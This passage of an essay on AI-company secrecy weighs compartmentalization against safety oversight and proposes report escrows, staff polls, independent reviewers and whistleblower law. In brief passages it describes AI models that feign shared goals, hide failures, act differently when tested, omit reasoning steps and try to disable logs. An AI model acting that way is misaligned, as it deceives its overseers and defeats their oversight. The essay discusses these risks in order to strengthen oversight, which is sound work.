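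Monitoring makes it harder for employees to look for the missing facts. At Level 3, requests for material from several compartments can set off an alarm meant to detect spies, and an employee who is only following up on an odd test result could set it off too. At Level 4, the company also watches for unusual meetings and analyzes the content of staff communications.

From Level 2 upwards, employees can report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. A company could easily extend this channel to concerns about dangerous models, although the people who used it still wouldn't learn about each other. At Level 4, people with powerful access must also take vacations and rotate their duties, so that a replacement has a chance to notice misconduct. The replacement might also notice a neglected safety test.

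The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that compartmentalization was essential, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. If compartmentalization kept people from noticing a danger, the harm could be much greater than any of these.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would intensify a dangerous race. In the essay AI Futures Project published in 2025, he explained why he changed his mind.

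Kokotajlo's argument starts with a company that has built AGI. Its leaders would want to hide it because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce new abilities, and he expected leaders to try to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build more powerful systems.

Only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff would then know what the system could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

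Secrecy would also make it harder to object. Kokotajlo expected the company to let the White House in on the secret, partly to protect itself. If an employee then went public, the president would be inclined to see them as a traitor rather than as someone giving a warning.

The people left to decide would have similar reasons to be optimistic. They would want to believe that they hadn't taken huge risks and that the safety methods they had approved worked. The AI might encourage these beliefs by pretending to share their goals. Kokotajlo worried most about failures in which a system tries to stop people from noticing that anything is wrong. Once people trust a highly capable system with enough access, one such failure could be catastrophic. He thought the most likely result was a dangerous system that its overseers believed to be safe. Even if the system was safe, those few people would have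 unprecedented power.

The claims about access follow fairly directly from secrecy, but the claim about shared blind spots is harder to establish. Kokotajlo recalled that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then did calculations and concluded that it wouldn't, so a small, secret group did take an alarming possibility seriously. But he said arguments about AGI would have similar stakes and involve fewer calculations and more speculation.

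He proposed that companies publish both their case for a model's safety and the test scores of their best internal systems. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Employees could criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission, which would let worried colleagues find each other. Many more people could then challenge the company's decisions, though the same small group would still make them.

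Kokotajlo admitted that this would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He thought China would find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That argument is less convincing for American competitors, which probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. He expected rivals to race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced. He wasn't certain of his overall argument, and he was even less sure of his specific proposals.

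### A scenario and a report on internal use

Kokotajlo and four co-authors had included similar ideas in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario written to make their forecasts concrete. In it, an American company called OpenBrain lets only a small internal group, its leaders and some officials know how capable its best model is. Chinese spies steal the weights anyway. A later model, which thinks in a form that people can't read, turns out to have goals of its own, and a whistleblower tells the press.

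A small committee then has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending it presses on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it slows down, brings in outside researchers and returns to an AI design whose reasoning people can read, which helps them catch the problem. The story helps show how secrecy might go wrong. But what the outside researchers find is fictional, so it isn't evidence that outsiders would succeed.

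Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines what happens when companies use powerful AI internally without releasing it. Most outside scrutiny begins at release. Until then, a model with hidden goals could help build its successors, or a company could gain enormous power, without the public knowing. The paper recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules on who can use a model internally and for what, create an internal oversight board, and share critical information with selected outsiders, such as governments. A company can limit who uses a model and still tell many more people about its risks.

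### Where the two sides conflict

RAND's measures for protecting model weights rarely require a company to hide test results from its staff. Kokotajlo also wanted companies to guard their weights, so he and Aschenbrenner agree on much of this.

RAND's and Kokotajlo's proposals conflict at Level 5. RAND would keep weights on a network with no outside connection unless the company needed them for a product. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would need online access to models that the company hadn't released. They could also collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation. A company could reduce both risks by using fewer researchers and having them work on guarded premises, but it would lose many of the extra reviewers.

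Keeping designs secret causes a deeper conflict, because a design can be evidence of danger. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. Kokotajlo appears to accept that a company's code can stay secret, so his public safety case would have to persuade readers without revealing everything about how the model works. The dozens of people to whom Aschenbrenner would give access could include safety researchers, but they would need a reason for access other than helping to build the model.

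A company can protect its model weights and its algorithmic secrets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Level 4 for weights and Level 2 for algorithmic secrets. Such a company could make its weights very hard to steal while letting managers share a sensitive design with anyone who needed it to judge a risk. But a spy could steal the design more easily, and it could help a competitor build several generations of models.

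Supporters of secrecy can reply that stolen weights are a safety disaster. A thief can remove the safeguards, and doesn't have to pause if the company that built the model finds a danger and pauses. This is a strong argument for protecting weights, but a weaker one for hiding test results.

Critics similarly reply that a dangerous model inside a company is also a security threat. The threats that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered include a misaligned AI that causes secrets to leak. If too few people examine a model to notice that it has dangerous goals, it may expose the secrets that the company is trying to protect.

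### Which premises recent events support

Events in 2025 and 2026, such as the Google engineer's conviction and the friendly hack of OpenAI, are strong evidence that AI companies are vulnerable. But the hackers relied on a software bug and stolen login tokens, and the engineer was an insider. The experts advising Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless employees. Companies can fix many of these weaknesses without stopping safety researchers from talking to each other.

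Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading company would use its lead for safety has less support. When staff pressed for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors. Slowing down together doesn't require a lead, and it may be easier if companies know what the others are doing.

Kokotajlo's prediction that fewer people would see the evidence has partly come true. Anthropic stopped promising its full risk reports to all regular-clearance staff, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future models internal. But Anthropic still promises the reports to at least 200 people, far more than a few dozen. Both companies have also let in outside evaluators, which he expected secretive projects to resist. More than two dozen people told Axios about the internal debate over unreleased models.

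This doesn't refute him, because he was mainly describing what would happen once a company had AGI. A reply to the forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted that things would get that far in secret, arguing that the idea seems to require a sudden jump in ability and that competition would probably be intense. In November 2026, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about unreleased models, so neither company seemed to be far ahead. But two companies could each keep a secret from the public, even if each could guess what the other had.

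It is still unclear how much China already knows. Aschenbrenner saw weak security as a reason to lock companies down, while Kokotajlo saw it as a reason to tell the public more, since China would learn the secrets anyway. If companies kept China out, publishing what their systems can do would do more harm than Kokotajlo assumed. But he also argued that explaining why a system is safe wouldn't help a rival build one faster, and that argument doesn't depend on security being weak.

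## Ways to pool concerns without revealing secrets

A company with strict need-to-know rules can still let worried employees find each other, but an ordinary hotline doesn't do this. OpenAI (2026) says its hotline, the Integrity Line, has taken anonymous reports around the clock since April 2024. An employee can use it to report a concern about a restricted project without telling anyone outside the company, but she won't learn whether anyone else has reported the same thing.

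Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), staff should normally raise AI safety concerns in everyday discussion. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team, which runs the hotline. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the employee may simply hear that they are. This process isn't a formal investigation.

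Under OpenAI's policy, someone who holds only one piece of the evidence can still report a concern. To report in good faith, she needs a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, but she doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous. However, OpenAI shares what she reports only "on a strict need-to-know basis". If four people report the same model, Compliance may notice, but the policy doesn't require it to tell any of them about the others.

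AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but noted that it doesn't provide for regular reporting on how the system is used. A worried employee could learn something about her colleagues' concerns from even a quarterly count of safety reports.

### Holding reports until they match

An allegation escrow holds a confidential report and releases it only when enough matching reports have arrived. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often has to face disbelief and retaliation alone. It works in four steps:

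1. An employee deposits a signed report with an escrow agent, who keeps it confidential.
2. The agent checks whether it matches any earlier deposits.
3. If there are fewer matching reports than a threshold set in advance, the agent keeps waiting.
4. Once there are enough, the agent sends them all to the chosen authority at the same time.

Suppose an AI company sets the threshold at three and chooses a board committee to receive the reports. In March, a tester reports that an unreleased model behaves better when it seems to detect a test. In April, an engineer on another team reports that the model's written reasoning left out a step the model must have taken. Neither hears anything back. In May, a security analyst reports that the model tried to switch off a log. The committee now receives all three reports, with the names of the people who made them.

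Because nobody had to speak first or could copy the others, the reports are better evidence than three objections at a meeting, though they could still share a source, such as a faulty testing tool. The deposits don't need to contain secrets. Each could give just the model's codename, the type of concern and the employee's name, and the committee could then interview all three employees.

An escrow could also let each person choose how many others must file reports before theirs is released. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, designed one that releases a group of reports when the group is large enough for everyone in it. They thought someone accusing an employer might want 50 or even 5,000 others to report too.

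This would help the ten worried employees in the earlier example. The most cautious will speak only alongside nine others, so she asks the escrow to release her report only in a group of ten. If all ten deposit reports, the escrow releases them together. This works even if an access rule separates the employees or a colleague's firing has frightened the boldest, because no one has to go first.

Ayres and Unkovic were less keen on personal thresholds, which they thought would confuse people and lead to fewer complaints being released. In their simulation of harassment at a university, which used rough guesses about how victims behave, an escrow with a threshold of two raised the chance that a harassing professor would face investigation from 27% to 31%. Nearly 75% of deposits were never matched at that threshold, and 97% were never matched at a threshold of three.

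An escrow can reduce the number of complaints that get out, because some people who would have complained openly deposit a report and wait instead. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, rather than 10%, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation. At an AI company, the worst case would be a serious danger that only one person had seen. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn their reports into direct complaints at any time. An AI company should probably also have the escrow ask waiting depositors, before a model launches, whether to send their reports anyway.

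### Callisto's results

Callisto, a US nonprofit, built an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at universities. In the campus version, a student could ask it to hold a report until another student named the same person. The escrow then sent both reports to the school, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*.

By 2018, 13 universities with more than 100,000 students in total had adopted Callisto. Arun and colleagues cited figures showing that survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times more likely to report an assault than those who didn't. The average time before reporting had fallen from 11 months to 4. The results are encouraging, but people who visit a reporting site may already be more willing to report. The site also helped students report directly, so the results can't all be due to matching.

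Callisto later changed its process so that when two or more survivors enter the same identifier for a perpetrator, it notifies each of them separately and offers a meeting with a confidential advocate, after which they can decide what to do. About one in 40 people who used the matching system found a match, according to *Callisto*, a post by the law firm D Law Group that gives no source for the figure. Matches should be more common at an AI company, where hundreds of people may work on a few models.

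An escrow could also run out of money. Callisto once announced that it would probably have to close because of funding problems. Employees would need to know what would happen to their reports if an escrow shut down.

### Removing the single trusted operator

An employee might reasonably doubt that an escrow run by her company would keep a report about its chief executive confidential. Arun and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each report among several independent operators, none of whom can read it alone.

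The basic technique is called secret sharing. Suppose there are five operators and the system requires three of them to open a report. The software turns the report into a number and draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each operator gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three operators can recover the number. Two points fit infinitely many parabolas, so two operators learn nothing. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, but the idea is the same.)

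Further cryptography lets the operators compare reports without reading them, and check that a depositor is a registered employee without learning which one. Once enough reports match, a majority of operators can reveal the text and the names. Arun and colleagues recommend that a company register everyone when they join, because registering just after an incident would look suspicious. The operators also file fake reports at random times to hide when real ones arrive.

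The design still requires employees to trust that most of the operators won't collude. At an AI company, the operators might include a university, a union and an outside evaluator. Arun and colleagues built a prototype and found it fast enough for normal use, but that doesn't show that frightened employees would trust mathematics they can't check.

Hiding reports from the operator protects privacy, but it also prevents the operator from screening them. Ayres and Unkovic wanted a person to read deposits and hold back any made in bad faith.

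### How an escrow could fail at an AI company

If a system reveals reports once three of them match, two people could file fake reports to expose a real one. They might be managers looking for critics or spies looking for a model's weaknesses. Arun and colleagues tie every report to a real identity, so a match exposes the fakers too. Ayres and Unkovic would stop people from withdrawing a report for a year or two, which makes it harder to test the system and then back out. Neither measure would do much to deter a spy who was about to leave the country.

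Reports about a danger can be harder to match than students' reports naming a professor, because two engineers may describe the same danger in completely different words. Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology, has worked on this with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a system in which reports match if they have the same company and issue tag, such as "AI safety". At an AI company, that tag could cover concerns as different as a dangerous model, a rushed test and a broken sandbox. A narrower tag, such as a project's codename, would miss colleagues in other compartments who don't know they are working on the same model.

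Someone could read the reports and match them by meaning. TIME reported that Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at Psst, currently does this, but that she has sketched a version in which a secure AI model would read the reports and she would see only the matches. Employees reporting that an AI system was deceptive might not want another AI system to sort their reports.

*Too few people may use the escrow.* If each person worried about a model has a 30% chance of using it and the threshold is three reports, the chance of reaching the threshold is 96% when 20 people are worried, but 16% when only five are. The escrow would therefore be least useful on small projects, where employees may most need help finding each other.

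If only six people know about a test, an unsigned report describing it narrows the possible authors to those six. Published totals can also identify people. Ayres and Unkovic pointed out that a professor could learn very little from one more deposit at Yale as a whole, but might infer from one more at the law school that a particular student has complained. An AI company could reduce these risks by publishing totals for the whole company at fixed dates and sending released reports to people outside the project's management.

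Using an outside escrow can also mean revealing company secrets. Psst's tools can prove that someone works at a company without revealing her name. In one version, she sends a coded message disguised as a grocery list from her work email. But if she then deposits a confidential test result, she may be breaking her employment contract, and a company that monitors email for leaks might find the message suspicious.

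Employees who built their own system inside OpenAI could also get into trouble. The Raising Concerns Policy lists "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct. An escrow for a company's secrets therefore needs the company's permission, though the company shouldn't run it alone.

### Asking everyone at once

A company could run an anonymous poll, so that nobody has to file a complaint to share a concern. It could ask all its staff whether they think a model is safe enough to release, how likely they think it is to cause serious harm, and whether their view rests on something they saw at work that most colleagues haven't seen. It would then share the totals with everyone who took part, which the Manhattan Project didn't do with its 1945 poll in Chicago.

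If 40% of staff said in a poll that a model wasn't ready, that figure would become common knowledge among staff. If most of the worried people also said they had seen something unusual, the company would have good reason to compare their evidence. The poll could also collect the estimates needed for the earlier calculation with four teams.

The totals might still reveal something useful to a competitor, such as that most of a company's staff consider an unreleased model capable of automating research. The company could show the totals only to its own staff and keep codenames out of the questions, but it should expect the totals to leak.

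To protect small groups, a company could withhold results for teams of fewer than ten, but people might still work out those results by subtraction. Suppose 62 of 200 employees say they are worried, and the published results for every team except one add up to 58 worried people out of 194. The missing team must have four worried people out of six. To prevent this, the company would have to combine that team with another or publish only the overall total.

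A minimum group size also doesn't hide individual answers when everyone agrees. If all 12 members of a team say a launch is reckless, their manager knows how each of them answered. Ayres and Unkovic suggest a remedy for a similar problem, in which a professor wants to know whether his colleagues think he should retire. Their system reports only a random sample of the answers, and only if enough people reply. If he asks ten colleagues and sees five answers that all say yes, he can't be certain what any particular colleague said.

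Another method, called randomized response, protects people even from whoever runs the poll. Each person privately flips a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then reveals little about any individual. If 65% of answers are yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of staff are worried. The coin flips make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, it would usually be within 6 points of the truth, and with 100, within about 19.

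People can manipulate polls as well. An organized group could exaggerate its alarm without penalty, and a manager could hint at the answer she wants from her team. One-time codes would prevent repeat voting but not these problems. The company could also choose easy questions or hold the poll after announcing a launch. Asking the same questions before every release, and having outsiders help word them, would make this harder.

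### One reviewer who can see everything

Polls and escrows collect worries, so they are less useful when nobody is worried yet. In that case, someone has to look at the facts in different compartments. US government agencies have inspectors general who can do this. They investigate waste and misconduct, generally have access to all their agency's records, and report to both Congress and the agency's head.

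A 2019 complaint shows how such an office can handle partial knowledge. An intelligence official wrote to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The official hadn't witnessed most of the events but had heard consistent accounts from several colleagues. Atkinson found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed, and they received it within weeks. Trump fired Atkinson the following year.

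An AI company's reviewer could take reports from every project and look into any of them. If a tester reported that a model's reasoning had become harder to read, the reviewer could check whether another team had changed the model's training. The reviewer could then tell the tester that the concern was justified, or that others shared it, without explaining the training method.

But she would be an ideal target for a spy, because she would have access to every compartment. She would also have a lot to compare, because 20 restricted projects make 190 pairs, and a danger might show up only when someone combines facts from one particular pair. So she would need technical staff, and each of them would add to the risk of a leak.

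The reviewer's independence would matter as much as her access. Conjecture gave this kind of access to its chief executive, who had an interest in the projects going ahead. It would be better if the board appointed the reviewer and had to give a public reason for removing her. Atkinson's dismissal suggests that these rules wouldn't always protect her, though the complaint had reached Congress before he was dismissed.

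### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another such employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need "reasonable cause" to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

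Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. These employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the person who made the report every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy didn't explicitly promise either, though the company might do both in practice. But the policy seemed to open the channel to all staff, which is more than the law requires.

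SB 53 does little for employees who want to compare concerns. If a tester asks an engineer on another project whether he has noticed the same problem, the engineer probably isn't one of the people the act lets her tell, unless he has authority to investigate or fix it. An outside escrow isn't one of the permitted recipients either.

It is uncertain whether someone with one fragment could show reasonable cause, and courts have had little time to settle the question. In the four-team example, each team put the chance of danger at 14%. That is a substantial chance of catastrophe by ordinary standards, and the act doesn't require the danger to be more likely than not. The word "specific" could be a bigger obstacle. An employee with one odd test result might not be able to say what the danger is, and the facts that would make it specific may be in a compartment she can't access. Learning that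 two other people had reported the same model would strengthen her case.

The EU offers staff somewhat better options for reporting concerns. In November 2025, its AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. EU whistleblower protection was due to cover such reports from August 2026. OpenAI says in its policy that, in the EU, it protects good-faith reports of potential breaches even when how the law applies is uncertain. Going to the press is riskier because EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

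The United States had no equivalent federal law specifically for AI when AIWI reviewed the position in January 2026. Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is meant to cover safety concerns that existing laws miss. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Existing federal protection can also depend on where an employee reports first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they report only within their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

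AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures suggesting that 75% of people who successfully blew the whistle to the commission had first reported internally, and that 95% of people in its documented retaliation cases had done the same. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but a lawyer might reasonably advise an employee to skip the company's hotline. Companies that want to keep their secrets therefore have their own reason to make internal reporting safer.

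### What AI companies have tried

So far, AI companies have mostly tried hotlines and outside evaluators. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said its whistleblowing policy was public, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were private. Z.ai, a Chinese company, preferred not to answer. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025.

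Neither OpenAI's policy nor the published part of Anthropic's provides for matching reports or polling staff about danger. METR's employees at Anthropic come closest to a reviewer who can see everything, but their access reportedly excludes model architecture. A company could try a poll first, since it costs little and needs no new cryptography. It could start by asking about a model it has already released, because a leak of those results would do the least harm.
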